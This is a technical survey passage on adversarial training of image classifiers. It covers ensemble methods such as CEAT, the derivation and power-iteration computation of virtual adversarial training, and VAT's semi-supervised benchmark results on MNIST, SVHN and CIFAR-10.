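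A fair evaluation has to attack the ensemble's combined prediction, using gradients through every member, and continue until more steps and restarts no longer help. It should also try different losses, because averaging probabilities can hide useful gradients when a member is very confident. Grefenstette and colleagues attacked both the average probabilities and the average of the members' separate losses, and also tested an ensemble that averages logits. For transfer attacks, the attacker should be able to craft examples on ensembles trained with the same defence. Yang and colleagues included this harder test.

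### Adversarial training of members or of the whole

Adversarial training can attack each member of an ensemble separately or the ensemble as a whole. In member-level training, each network learns from perturbations computed on itself, so no member trains on perturbations computed on the members' average output, which the finished ensemble will face. In whole-ensemble training, all the members learn from perturbations computed on that average. This matches a white-box attack on the finished ensemble, but the individual members may be weak.

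Grefenstette and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 using joint training, weighting the clean and adversarial losses equally, with a seven-step attack at 8/255. They also trained a single wider network with roughly as many parameters as the two-member ensemble, so it required a similar amount of computation.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 500-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 44% |
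| One wider network | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | not reported | 47% |
| Two networks, trained as a whole | 87% | 52% |

Training the whole ensemble together made it five points more robust than either alternative of about the same size. Using four members instead of two raised clean accuracy to 88% but did not improve accuracy under 20-step PGD.

The members of the four-network ensemble were much less accurate alone. Their clean accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 79.1% and their accuracy under attack from 23.7% to 43.9%, compared with 87.6% and 49.7% for the ensemble. Dropping members to save computation could therefore make such an ensemble much less accurate. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that members may be more confident on the images where they are robust, which would give their correct answers more weight in the average, but they did not test this.

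Encouraging diversity among ensemble members can also conflict with adversarial training. When Yang and colleagues combined DVERGE with adversarial training of the whole ensemble, it had higher clean accuracy and resisted transferred attacks better than with adversarial training alone. However, it was less resistant to larger white-box perturbations, which they attributed to the fragile features that DVERGE encourages members to use.

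### Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training

In September 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT) in *Learning from Peers*. It trains on perturbations computed on the whole ensemble and concentrates on images that divide the members. If members $b$ and $c$ disagree about an image, member $a$ can decide the ensemble's answer. While training $a$, CEAT therefore adds the penalty

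$$\mu\, e^{\mu |p^{(b)}_y(x^{\mathrm{adv}}) - p^{(c)}_y(x^{\mathrm{adv}})|}\; \big\|p^{(a)}(x^{\mathrm{adv}}) - p^{(a)}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

to its cross-entropy on the adversarial example. If $b$ gives the true class 0.9 and $c$ gives it 0.2, then with $\mu = 5$ the exponential factor is about 33, compared with 1 when they agree. A similar penalty with weight $\lambda$ pulls the output on the clean image towards its label.

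The table gives results for three ResNet-20 networks at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. LAFED (2024) diversifies the members' internal features, and FASTEN (2023) is a faster ensemble method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD, 20 steps | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% | 60.0% | 15.8% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% | 57.5% | 16.0% |
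| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% | 54.0% | 18.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| LAFED | 86.9% | 49.2% | 46.0% | 59.3% | 21.5% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% | 53.9% | 22.3% |
| CEAT, λ = 5, μ = 1 | 89.1% | 52.1% | 46.7% | 63.9% | 24.2% |
| CEAT, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 27.7% |

Li and colleagues combined ADP and GAL with adversarial training, so both do far better here than in the earlier white-box tests, despite the larger budget. These figures are therefore not evidence that the original defences work without adversarial training.

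Much of CEAT's lead also comes from its underlying ensemble, which had 85.5% clean accuracy without the new penalties and 56.4% under PGD, five points above FASTEN. Li and colleagues gave each member its own optimiser and trained on whole-ensemble perturbations, whereas ADP, GAL and TRS shared one optimiser and the other three methods used member-level perturbations. The new penalties added 2.9 points under PGD. Their effect against stronger attacks is unclear because there is no AutoAttack result for the version without them.

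Raising $\mu$ further improved accuracy under PGD but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack, which suggests that part of the PGD gain is masking. Li and colleagues report no attack designed against CEAT. Using three different architectures or adding a fourth member gave 52.8% to 53.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, only two to three points above the single ResNet-18 with PGD training and averaged weights in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

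## How virtual adversarial training finds its perturbation

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced virtual adversarial training (VAT) in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Unlike the methods described so far, VAT does not need a label for each training image. It looks for the small perturbation that most changes the model's output distribution, then trains the model so that this distribution changes less under the perturbation.

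### The loss

Let $p(x;\theta)$ be the model's output distribution for input $x$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the current parameters, which the update treats as constants. The virtual adversarial perturbation is

$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(x+r;\hat\theta)\big)$$

and the penalty for that input is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(x+r_{\mathrm{vadv}};\theta)\big)$$

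LDS stands for local distributional smoothness, although a large value means the model is not smooth. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the divergence, so larger values meant smoother models. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues dropped the minus sign in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), but parts of their discussion still follow the old convention.

The 2017 derivation starts from ordinary adversarial training, where the target is the true distribution over classes. For a labelled image, a probability of 1 on the label approximates this distribution. An unlabelled image has no label, so Miyato and colleagues use the model's current output as a "virtual" label, which gives the method its name. If the model gives a photograph 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat, the penalty pulls its output on the perturbed photograph towards those probabilities.

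Miyato and colleagues defend using the model's output in place of the true label by arguing that the two should be close when there are many labelled examples. This argument is weak for semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. If the model confidently mistakes an unlabelled image of a dog for a cat, the penalty trains it to classify the perturbed image as a cat too. Only the labelled examples can correct the mistake, through their effect on the shared parameters.

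With $N_l$ labelled and $N_u$ unlabelled inputs, the full objective is

$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} -\log p_y(x;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{\text{all inputs}} \mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, and the clean loss always has a weight of 1. In the joint loss, $\alpha$ divided a fixed total weight between clean and adversarial examples. Labelled inputs contribute to both terms, and unlabelled inputs contribute only to the penalty.

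Miyato and colleagues illustrated the effect with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane, using a network with 50 hidden units. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through the clusters of points, and the penalty was largest for the points near it. Smoothing the output around those points moved the boundary out of the clusters, so points in the same cluster received the same label. This helps only if the clusters match the classes. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, made this condition explicit by assuming that the best boundary runs through regions with little data. They proved that, under this assumption, a classifier that fits the labelled data and is stable under small perturbations approaches the best possible classifier as the number of labels grows. Their proof covers an idealised penalty that counts changed predictions.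 VAT replaces this count with a divergence that it can differentiate.

### Why the gradient at the clean input is useless

The fast gradient sign method works because the loss on a label usually has a slope at the clean input. The divergence has none. If $q$ is the output at $x+r$ and $z_k$ the logit of class $k$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (q_k - p_k)\,\nabla_r z_k$$

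At $r=0$ the two distributions are equal, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero, so a linear approximation cannot show which direction increases the divergence most.

The next term of the Taylor expansion does distinguish between directions. For small $r$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big) \approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H r$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to $r$, taken at $r=0$. It has a simple form:

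$$H = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(\nabla_x \log p_k)(\nabla_x \log p_k)^\top$$

This is the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to the input, as *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) points out. Computing it requires only first derivatives of the model. Differentiating $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$ twice also produces $-\sum_k \nabla^2 p_k$, but this term is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

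An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that multiplication by $H$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Among all perturbations of length at most $\varepsilon$, the quadratic form is largest along the eigenvector $u$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$:

$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}} \approx \pm\,\varepsilon u, \qquad \max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} \tfrac12\, r^\top H r = \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2 \lambda_1$$

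This is the reason for using the L2 norm. Under an L-infinity budget, the best perturbation is generally not an eigenvector.

### Power iteration

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, $H$ has more than nine million entries, and finding all its eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of 3,072. VAT avoids this with power iteration, which starts from a random unit vector $d$ and repeats

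$$d \leftarrow \frac{Hd}{\|Hd\|_2}$$

Each multiplication scales the component of $d$ along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The component along $u$ therefore grows relative to the rest, unless it started at zero.

The product $Hd$ doesn't require the matrix either. It is the rate at which the gradient of the divergence changes as $r$ moves along $d$, so one can estimate it from gradients at two nearby points:

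$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big|_{r=\xi d} - \nabla_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big|_{r=0}}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}$$

The second gradient is zero, so a single backward pass is enough. Dividing by $\xi$ makes no difference because the next step rescales the result to length 1. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues noted that one can also compute $Hd$ exactly for neural networks, but this was awkward in some software at the time.

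The step $\xi$ is used only to find the direction and is separate from the budget $\varepsilon$. Miyato and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ in 2017, which is close to the limit of single-precision arithmetic. A random unit vector for a CIFAR-10 image has components of typical size 1/√3,072, or 0.018, so this $\xi$ changes each pixel value by about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding would cancel most of the changes to bright pixels. Shadow, a code library for semi-supervised learning, uses $\xi = 1$ by default and can warn the user when a smaller value makes the perturbation collapse to zero. The exact value may not matter much once $\xi$ is large enough to avoid this. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, used $\xi = 10$ for a closely related method and saw no significant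 effect from changing it.

### How many iterations?

Miyato and colleagues found that one iteration was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, test error with one, two and four iterations differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The size of the penalty also changed sharply from zero iterations to one, then levelled off. They inferred that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second, and warned that this might not hold for other models and datasets.

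The levelling off is weaker evidence for that than it seems. If the two largest eigenvalues were equal, any direction in the plane of their eigenvectors would be equally good, and further iterations would not improve it. Even when the second eigenvalue is half the first, a starting vector with equal components along both eigenvectors reaches 90% of the maximum after one iteration and 97% after two.

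More generally, the first iteration brings a big improvement because $H$ has few nonzero eigenvalues. The $K$ gradients in the formula for $H$ are linearly dependent, since $\sum_k p_k \nabla_x \log p_k = 0$, so at most $K-1$ eigenvalues are nonzero. With ten classes and 3,072 input dimensions, that is at most nine of 3,072. A random vector therefore lies almost entirely in directions that do not affect the output to second order, and one multiplication by $H$ removes all of its components in those directions.

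### One training update

With one power iteration, an update goes as follows.

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and store their output distributions as constants.
2. Draw a Gaussian random vector for each input and rescale it to length 1, which gives $d$.
3. Run $x + \xi d$ through the network, compute the divergence from the stored output, and backpropagate to the input. This gives the gradient $g$.
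4. Set $r = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$.
5. Run $x + r$ through the network, compute the divergence from the stored output again, and backpropagate to the parameters.
6. Add $\alpha$ times this gradient to the gradient of the labelled loss, and adjust the parameters.

With one power iteration, the penalty takes three forward and two backward passes. If the labelled loss uses the same images, it can share the first forward pass and needs one more backward pass. The total is then three of each, compared with one of each for ordinary training and two of each for the joint loss of Goodfellow and colleagues. Each further iteration adds one forward and one backward pass.

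This is why Miyato and colleagues say that VAT needs at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. Semi-supervised learning can need more per update, because it usually applies the penalty to a larger batch. For MNIST, they used 64 images for the labelled loss and 256 for the penalty. If a forward and a backward pass take the same amount of computation, each update needs 64 × 2 + 256 × 5 = 1,408 passes over single images, 11 times the 128 needed for the labelled loss alone.

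Step 5 treats two quantities as constants, although both depend on the parameters. One is the perturbation $r$. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues found that the derivative of $r$ with respect to the parameters fluctuated so much that including it made the regularisation ineffective. Leaving it out gave smoother models that generalised better.

The other constant is the clean output. If it weren't held fixed, the model could reduce the penalty by moving its clean prediction towards its perturbed one, as well as by moving the perturbed prediction towards the clean one. Holding the clean output fixed improved generalisation further. Terjék also found this important when he repeated a semi-supervised CIFAR-10 experiment. But when he used the method to regularise the critic of a generative adversarial network (the part that scores real and generated images), letting both outputs change worked best.

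### A missing factor in the published algorithm

Step 4 multiplies by $\varepsilon$, but the algorithm printed in the 2017 paper sets $r$ to $g/\|g\|_2$, which would give every perturbation a length of 1 whatever the budget. The omission is almost certainly a mistake, because the equation the algorithm is based on includes $\varepsilon$, and the 2015 algorithm returns $\varepsilon d$. The attack library CleverHans multiplies by the budget in its last step, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) also describes a version that adds $\varepsilon d$ to the input.

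The factor matters a great deal in practice. The instructions for Miyato and colleagues' released code, *vat tf*, set $\varepsilon = 10$ for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for SVHN, without data augmentation. Someone who followed the printed algorithm on CIFAR-10 would perturb each image by a tenth of the intended length. (These lengths are not comparable with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale, because the code whitens the CIFAR-10 images first.)

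### A worked example

The two-input logistic model used earlier is small enough to check every step by hand. The numbers that follow are a new calculation, not a published result. The model has $w = (3,4)$ and gives one class a probability of $p = 0.9$, and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

For logistic regression, the Hessian is

$$H = p(1-p)\,ww^\top = 0.09 \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 1.08 \\ 1.08 & 1.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

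The Hessian's leading eigenvector is $w/\|w\|_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with eigenvalue 0.09 × 25 = 2.25. The other eigenvalue is zero, because moving parallel to the decision boundary doesn't change the output.

Suppose the random start is $d = (1, 0)$. Then $Hd = (0.81, 1.08)$, which has length 1.35, and rescaling it to unit length gives exactly $(0.6, 0.8)$. One iteration finds this direction, up to sign, from any start that is not parallel to the boundary. The finite difference doesn't change the direction, because the gradient of the divergence is $(q-p)\,w$ at every point. The perturbation is $r = (0.12, 0.16)$, and the quadratic estimate of the divergence is ½ × 0.2² × 2.25 = 0.045.

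This perturbation moves the input away from the boundary. It raises the logit by 1 and the probability from 0.9 to 0.961, giving a true divergence of 0.035. The opposite perturbation, $(-0.12, -0.16)$, lowers the probability to 0.768, giving a true divergence of 0.059. The worst perturbation is therefore the one towards the boundary, but the quadratic form can't be used to choose between the two because it has the same value for $r$ and $-r$.

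| Budget ε | Quadratic estimate | True divergence towards the boundary | True divergence away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 | 0.00044 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.294 | 0.110 |

Choosing the wrong sign reduces the divergence by about 5% at a budget of 0.02 and by almost two thirds at 0.4. In this example, the true effect of the worst perturbation is above the quadratic estimate at every budget. The largest eigenvalue, which *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) presents as a bound on that effect, is therefore a bound only approximately, and only for small perturbations.

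### Choosing the sign

In VAT, the random start determines the sign of the perturbation. Starting from $(-1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$ would have produced the perturbation towards the boundary. More iterations don't change the sign, because $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, so multiplying by it never reverses the component along $u$. In the logistic model, half of all random starts lead away from the boundary.

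Kim and colleagues proved that for logistic regression, the true virtual adversarial perturbation always points towards the decision boundary if the budget is small enough. They proposed computing the divergence for both signs of the perturbation and keeping the sign that gives the larger divergence, and reported that this improved VAT. Shadow does the same by default, which takes two extra forward passes. According to its documentation, the original implementation doesn't make this correction.

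Adversarial training with labels avoids this ambiguity because the gradient of the loss on a label has a definite sign. When the model classifies the input correctly, both the labelled and the virtual attack move it towards the decision boundary. When the model misclassifies the input, the labelled attack pushes it further into the wrong class, while the virtual attack still moves it towards the boundary.

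### Computing the eigenvector exactly

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, replace power iteration with an exact calculation. They place the $K$ gradients $\nabla_x \log p_k$ in the columns of a matrix $Q$ and the probabilities on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, so that $H = Q\Lambda Q^\top$. The much smaller $K \times K$ matrix

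$$B = \Lambda^{1/2} Q^\top Q \Lambda^{1/2}$$

has the same nonzero eigenvalues. If $v$ is its leading eigenvector, then $Q\Lambda^{1/2}v$ points along the leading eigenvector of $H$. In the logistic example, the columns of $Q$ are $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(-2.7, -3.6)$, and

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.225 & -0.675 \\ -0.675 & 2.025 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has eigenvalues 2.25 and 0, as it should.

The method requires a gradient for every class, which normally means ten backward passes for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny-ImageNet, compared with one for a single power iteration. Even then, it solves only the quadratic problem exactly. That solution leaves the eigenvector's overall sign undetermined, and Wei and colleagues' algorithm has no step that chooses it. The algorithm also takes the sign of each component and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, although the eigenvector is optimal for an L2 budget,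 not an L-infinity one. The two budgets lead to the same sign pattern when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, but the patterns can differ when several are.

Wei and colleagues use these perturbations in a labelled cross-entropy loss that weights clean and perturbed images equally, so their method is a form of joint training. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition*, a 2026 paper on classifying radio signals, still uses the original approximation and repeats its second-order derivation.

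### The roles of α and ε

Substituting the quadratic estimate into the objective gives, for small $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{labelled loss} + \tfrac12\,\alpha\varepsilon^2 \times \text{average of } \lambda_1(x)$$

Only the product $\alpha\varepsilon^2$ matters here, so doubling $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by four. Miyato and colleagues therefore fixed $\alpha = 1$ and tuned $\varepsilon$ alone. When they varied both on MNIST, $\alpha = 1$ also gave the best validation results.

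With larger perturbations, $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are no longer interchangeable. In the worked example, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the true worst-case divergence by 5.0 instead of 4. A larger $\varepsilon$ also extends the penalty to more distant inputs, whereas a larger $\alpha$ only increases the penalty on the same ones. The best value of $\varepsilon$ may be well outside the small-$\varepsilon$ range. On CIFAR-10, the value with the best validation accuracy produced images that Miyato and colleagues described as "on the verge of total corruption". At larger values, the method smoothed the output over unnatural images and accuracy fell.

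The estimate also shows how VAT differs from weight decay. For the logistic model, the penalty on one input is

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha\varepsilon^2\, p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2$$

The factor $\|w\|_2^2$ also appears in L2 weight decay, but here $p(1-p)$ makes the penalty largest at the decision boundary. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\alpha = 1$ and the same weights, the penalty is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$, 0.045 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.005 at $p = 0.99$. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights or by moving the boundary away from the data.

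Because VAT holds the clean output fixed, its updates can favour the second option. For example, suppose the clean input is $(0.300, 0.324)$, the perturbation points towards the boundary and the bias starts at zero. One gradient step on the penalty with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to $(3.024, 4.022)$ and the bias to 0.132. The weights grow slightly, but the distance from the input to the boundary increases from 0.44 to 0.47, and the worst-case divergence falls from 0.059 to 0.053.

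VAT also penalises the function that the model computes, regardless of how its parameters are written. For linear regression with weights $\theta$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which has the same form as weight decay. But if the model stores the cube root of each weight as its parameter, weight decay penalises the cube roots, while VAT still penalises the weights. Terjék showed that VAT is a special case of limiting a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, if the KL divergence is replaced with a true distance.

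### Why not use random noise?

Without any power iterations, step 4 would simply use a random vector of length $\varepsilon$. Miyato and colleagues called this random perturbation training and used it as a control. For a uniformly random direction among $n$ inputs, the average of the quadratic form is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\, r^\top H r\big] = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n)$$

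*Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others* (Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko, 2016) had drawn the same contrast between VAT, which penalises the largest eigenvalue, and random noise, which penalises the sum of all eigenvalues.

The two penalties can rank models differently. Suppose one model has eigenvalues 2.25 and 0 at some input, and another has 1.2 and 1.2. Random noise penalises the first model less, because its eigenvalues sum to 2.25 instead of 2.4. VAT penalises the second less, because its most sensitive direction is about half as sensitive as the first model's.

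At the same $\varepsilon$, random noise also gives a far weaker penalty than the worst-case perturbation when inputs are high-dimensional. In the two-input example, the quadratic approximation averages 0.0225 over random noise, half its worst case. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero, so the average is at most 9/3,072 (0.3%) of the worst case. A larger $\alpha$ can make up for this, but random noise still penalises the sum of the eigenvalues.

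Random noise also makes training less stable, because each draw smooths the model in a different direction. With many power iterations, the perturbation settles on one direction, apart from its sign. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient, relative to its average size, was up to three times as large for random noise as for VAT.

Miyato and colleagues tested whether VAT's lower gradient variance explained its advantage by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations per update, which should reduce the standard deviation due to the random draws to a third. They also gave random noise its best value of $\alpha$, 7, and left VAT at 1. Random noise still did worse on test data, so the lower variance cannot be the only reason for VAT's advantage. They attributed the rest to the maximum in the objective, which concentrates the smoothing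 on the direction where the model is most sensitive.

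## What virtual adversarial training does for accuracy

A smoother model is not necessarily more accurate. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues tested whether their penalty lowers error on clean test images, first with all the training labels and then with very few.

### With every label

The MNIST experiments used a network with four fully connected hidden layers, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used a convolutional network with dropout. The table gives test errors averaged over repeated runs.

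| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| Random perturbations | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Adversarial with labels, L-infinity budget | 0.79% | |
| Adversarial with labels, L2 budget | 0.71% | |
| VAT | 0.64% | 5.81% |

VAT had the lowest error on both datasets, but random perturbations alone achieved more than half of its improvement on MNIST and over two fifths on CIFAR-10.

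The L2 version is the fairest label-based comparison because VAT uses the same norm. VAT misclassified seven fewer of the 10,000 MNIST test images than the L2 version did, and the standard deviation between runs was three to five images. Replacing the true label with the model's own output therefore did not reduce accuracy on MNIST and may have improved it slightly.

Architecture made a bigger difference than VAT on CIFAR-10. DenseNet, a 190-layer network, had a published error of 3.46% without VAT. Miyato and colleagues chose a smaller network so that they could attribute the improvement to the training method.

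### With few labels

VAT can also use images without labels, so tests with few labels are more informative. In these tests, the network trained on a small labelled subset and used the remaining training images without their labels.

| Dataset and number of labels | Random perturbations | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
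| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

The direction of the perturbation mattered most with 100 MNIST labels, where random perturbations produced five times as many errors as VAT. Results with random perturbations also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points compared with 0.03 for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the gap between the two methods was 0.31 points, which was smaller than the variation between runs with random perturbations.

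Several methods based on generative models, which also learn what the images look like, did better than VAT with 100 MNIST labels. The best, a generative adversarial network, had an error of 0.93%, but its error on CIFAR-10 was 18.63% with practically the same classifier that VAT used.

On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, VAT had errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four power iterations, and the standard deviations were 0.16 to 0.38 points. On MNIST, training with random perturbations still performed worse than VAT, even when it averaged nine perturbations per update.

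### The entropy term

For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues also tried adding a second penalty, the average entropy of the model's outputs:

$$\frac{1}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{\text{all inputs}}\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x;\theta)\log p_k(x;\theta)\Big)$$

Entropy is low when the model is confident. Output probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. The term therefore pushes the model toward a confident prediction for every image, whether or not the prediction is correct.

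The VAT and entropy penalties each rule out a bad solution that the other allows. A model that gives two classes equal probability everywhere around an unlabelled image has a VAT penalty of zero, because its output never changes, but its entropy is high. A model that switches from one confident prediction to another very close to an image has low entropy but a large VAT penalty. A model can lower both penalties by being confident at the image and keeping its decision boundary away from it.

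The table gives results for the larger network, with 1,000 labels for SVHN and 4,000 for CIFAR-10. Augmentation means that training also used small random shifts and horizontal flips of the images.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN, augmented | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 5.77% | 14.18% | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| VAT with the entropy term | 4.28% | 13.15% | 3.86% | 10.55% |

The entropy term lowered the error by about 1.5 points on SVHN and by 0.8 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-10. Augmentation helped much more on CIFAR-10, lowering the error by 2.6 to 2.8 points with or without the entropy term. The errors of 3.86% on SVHN and 10.55% on CIFAR-10 were the lowest published at the time. The next-best method on CIFAR-10, at 11.29%, used much heavier augmentation, including rotation, stretching and shearing.

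### The cluster assumption

Unlabelled images can help only if their positions carry information about their classes. VAT relies on the cluster assumption, which is that the best decision boundary runs through regions with little data. Kim and colleagues use this assumption as the condition in their proof.

A simplified example on a line shows how a label spreads. Suppose the points in each class are 1 apart, a gap of 3 separates the two classes, and only one point in each class has a label. Assume training succeeds completely, so the prediction never changes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of any point. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5, the neighbourhoods of adjacent points in a class overlap, so both points must get the same prediction. The label then spreads from point to point until it covers the class. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1.5, the neighbourhoods of the two classes also overlap, and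 the penalty conflicts with the labels.

So $\varepsilon$ must be more than half the largest gap within a class and less than half the gap between classes. If the points within a class were 4 apart, no value would work. VAT is less strict, because it penalises changes in the output without forbidding them, and a network's predictions may be smooth for other reasons. But the same conflict can still arise in practice.

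VAT perturbs each example within a ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$, which extends equally in all directions and so cannot follow a long, curved class. Suzuki and Sato (2020) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* on a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. Each crescent was a class with 10 labelled and 30 unlabelled points. With a small $\varepsilon$, the decision boundary cut through a crescent. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the perturbations reached into the other crescent, so VAT could not make the output consistent within each neighbourhood.

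Their remedy is to search over transformations instead of added noise. If $f_\phi$ changes an image according to parameters $\phi$, such as the size of a shift or a colour change, the method looks for

$$\phi_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\phi\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(f_\phi(x))\big)$$

Power iteration still works if $f_\phi$ is differentiable in $\phi$ and some value of $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged. VAT is the special case $f_\phi(x) = x + \phi$. Suzuki and Sato report lower errors than VAT's on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their success on the crescents is weaker evidence because they rotated the points along each crescent's known shape, which they acknowledge amounts to using the labels.

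The cluster assumption can also fail because of the choice of unlabelled data. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier for ten people's faces that also trains on unlabelled photographs of strangers. Almost none of the strangers belong to the ten classes, so their clusters are little help in placing the boundaries. VAT would still pull the boundaries away from them, and the entropy term would push the model to identify each stranger confidently as one of the ten. Standard benchmarks hide this problem because they create unlabelled data by deleting labels from a dataset where every image belongs to a known class. When Oliver and colleagues gave the unlabelled data a different mix of classes, the accuracy of semi-supervised methods could drop drastically.

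### A controlled comparison

Miyato and colleagues did not report how accurate their networks were when trained on only the labelled images, so their results do not show how much the unlabelled images contributed. They also took most of the competing results from other papers, which used different networks and training schedules.

Oliver and colleagues removed these differences. They implemented each method, including training on the labelled images alone, on the same 28-layer Wide ResNet and gave each one 1,000 trials to tune its settings. They then replaced the tuned settings with simpler ones, shared across methods where possible.

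The comparison included three other ways to use unlabelled images. The Π-Model penalises differences between the network's outputs on two randomly altered passes of the same image. Mean Teacher penalises differences between the network's output and that of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's own. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's confident predictions as true labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
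|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with the entropy term | 13.13% | 5.35% |

VAT reduced the error by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than half on SVHN. It clearly beat the other methods on CIFAR-10 and tied with Mean Teacher on SVHN. The entropy term helped again, but by only 0.3 points on SVHN, compared with about 1.5 in 2017.

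An earlier paper reported that the Π-Model reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 34.85% to 12.36%, a gain of more than 22 points. In the controlled comparison, the gain was less than four points, mainly because the tuned baseline, trained on labelled images alone, performed much better than that paper had suggested.

When labels were scarce, pretraining on another labelled dataset sometimes worked better than using unlabelled images. A network trained first on ImageNet and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images had an error of 12.09%, lower than any of the semi-supervised methods. Pretraining requires a large labelled dataset of similar images, and some of the ImageNet classes resembled those in CIFAR-10.

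All these experiments also used more labels than their headings suggest. The CIFAR-10 validation set, used to choose settings, contained 5,000 labelled images, more than the labelled training set. The SVHN validation set was about seven times as large as the labelled training set. Someone who had only 4,000 labels would have much less data for choosing $\varepsilon$, and someone with 9,000 would probably train on most of them.

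### Strong augmentation and pseudo-labels

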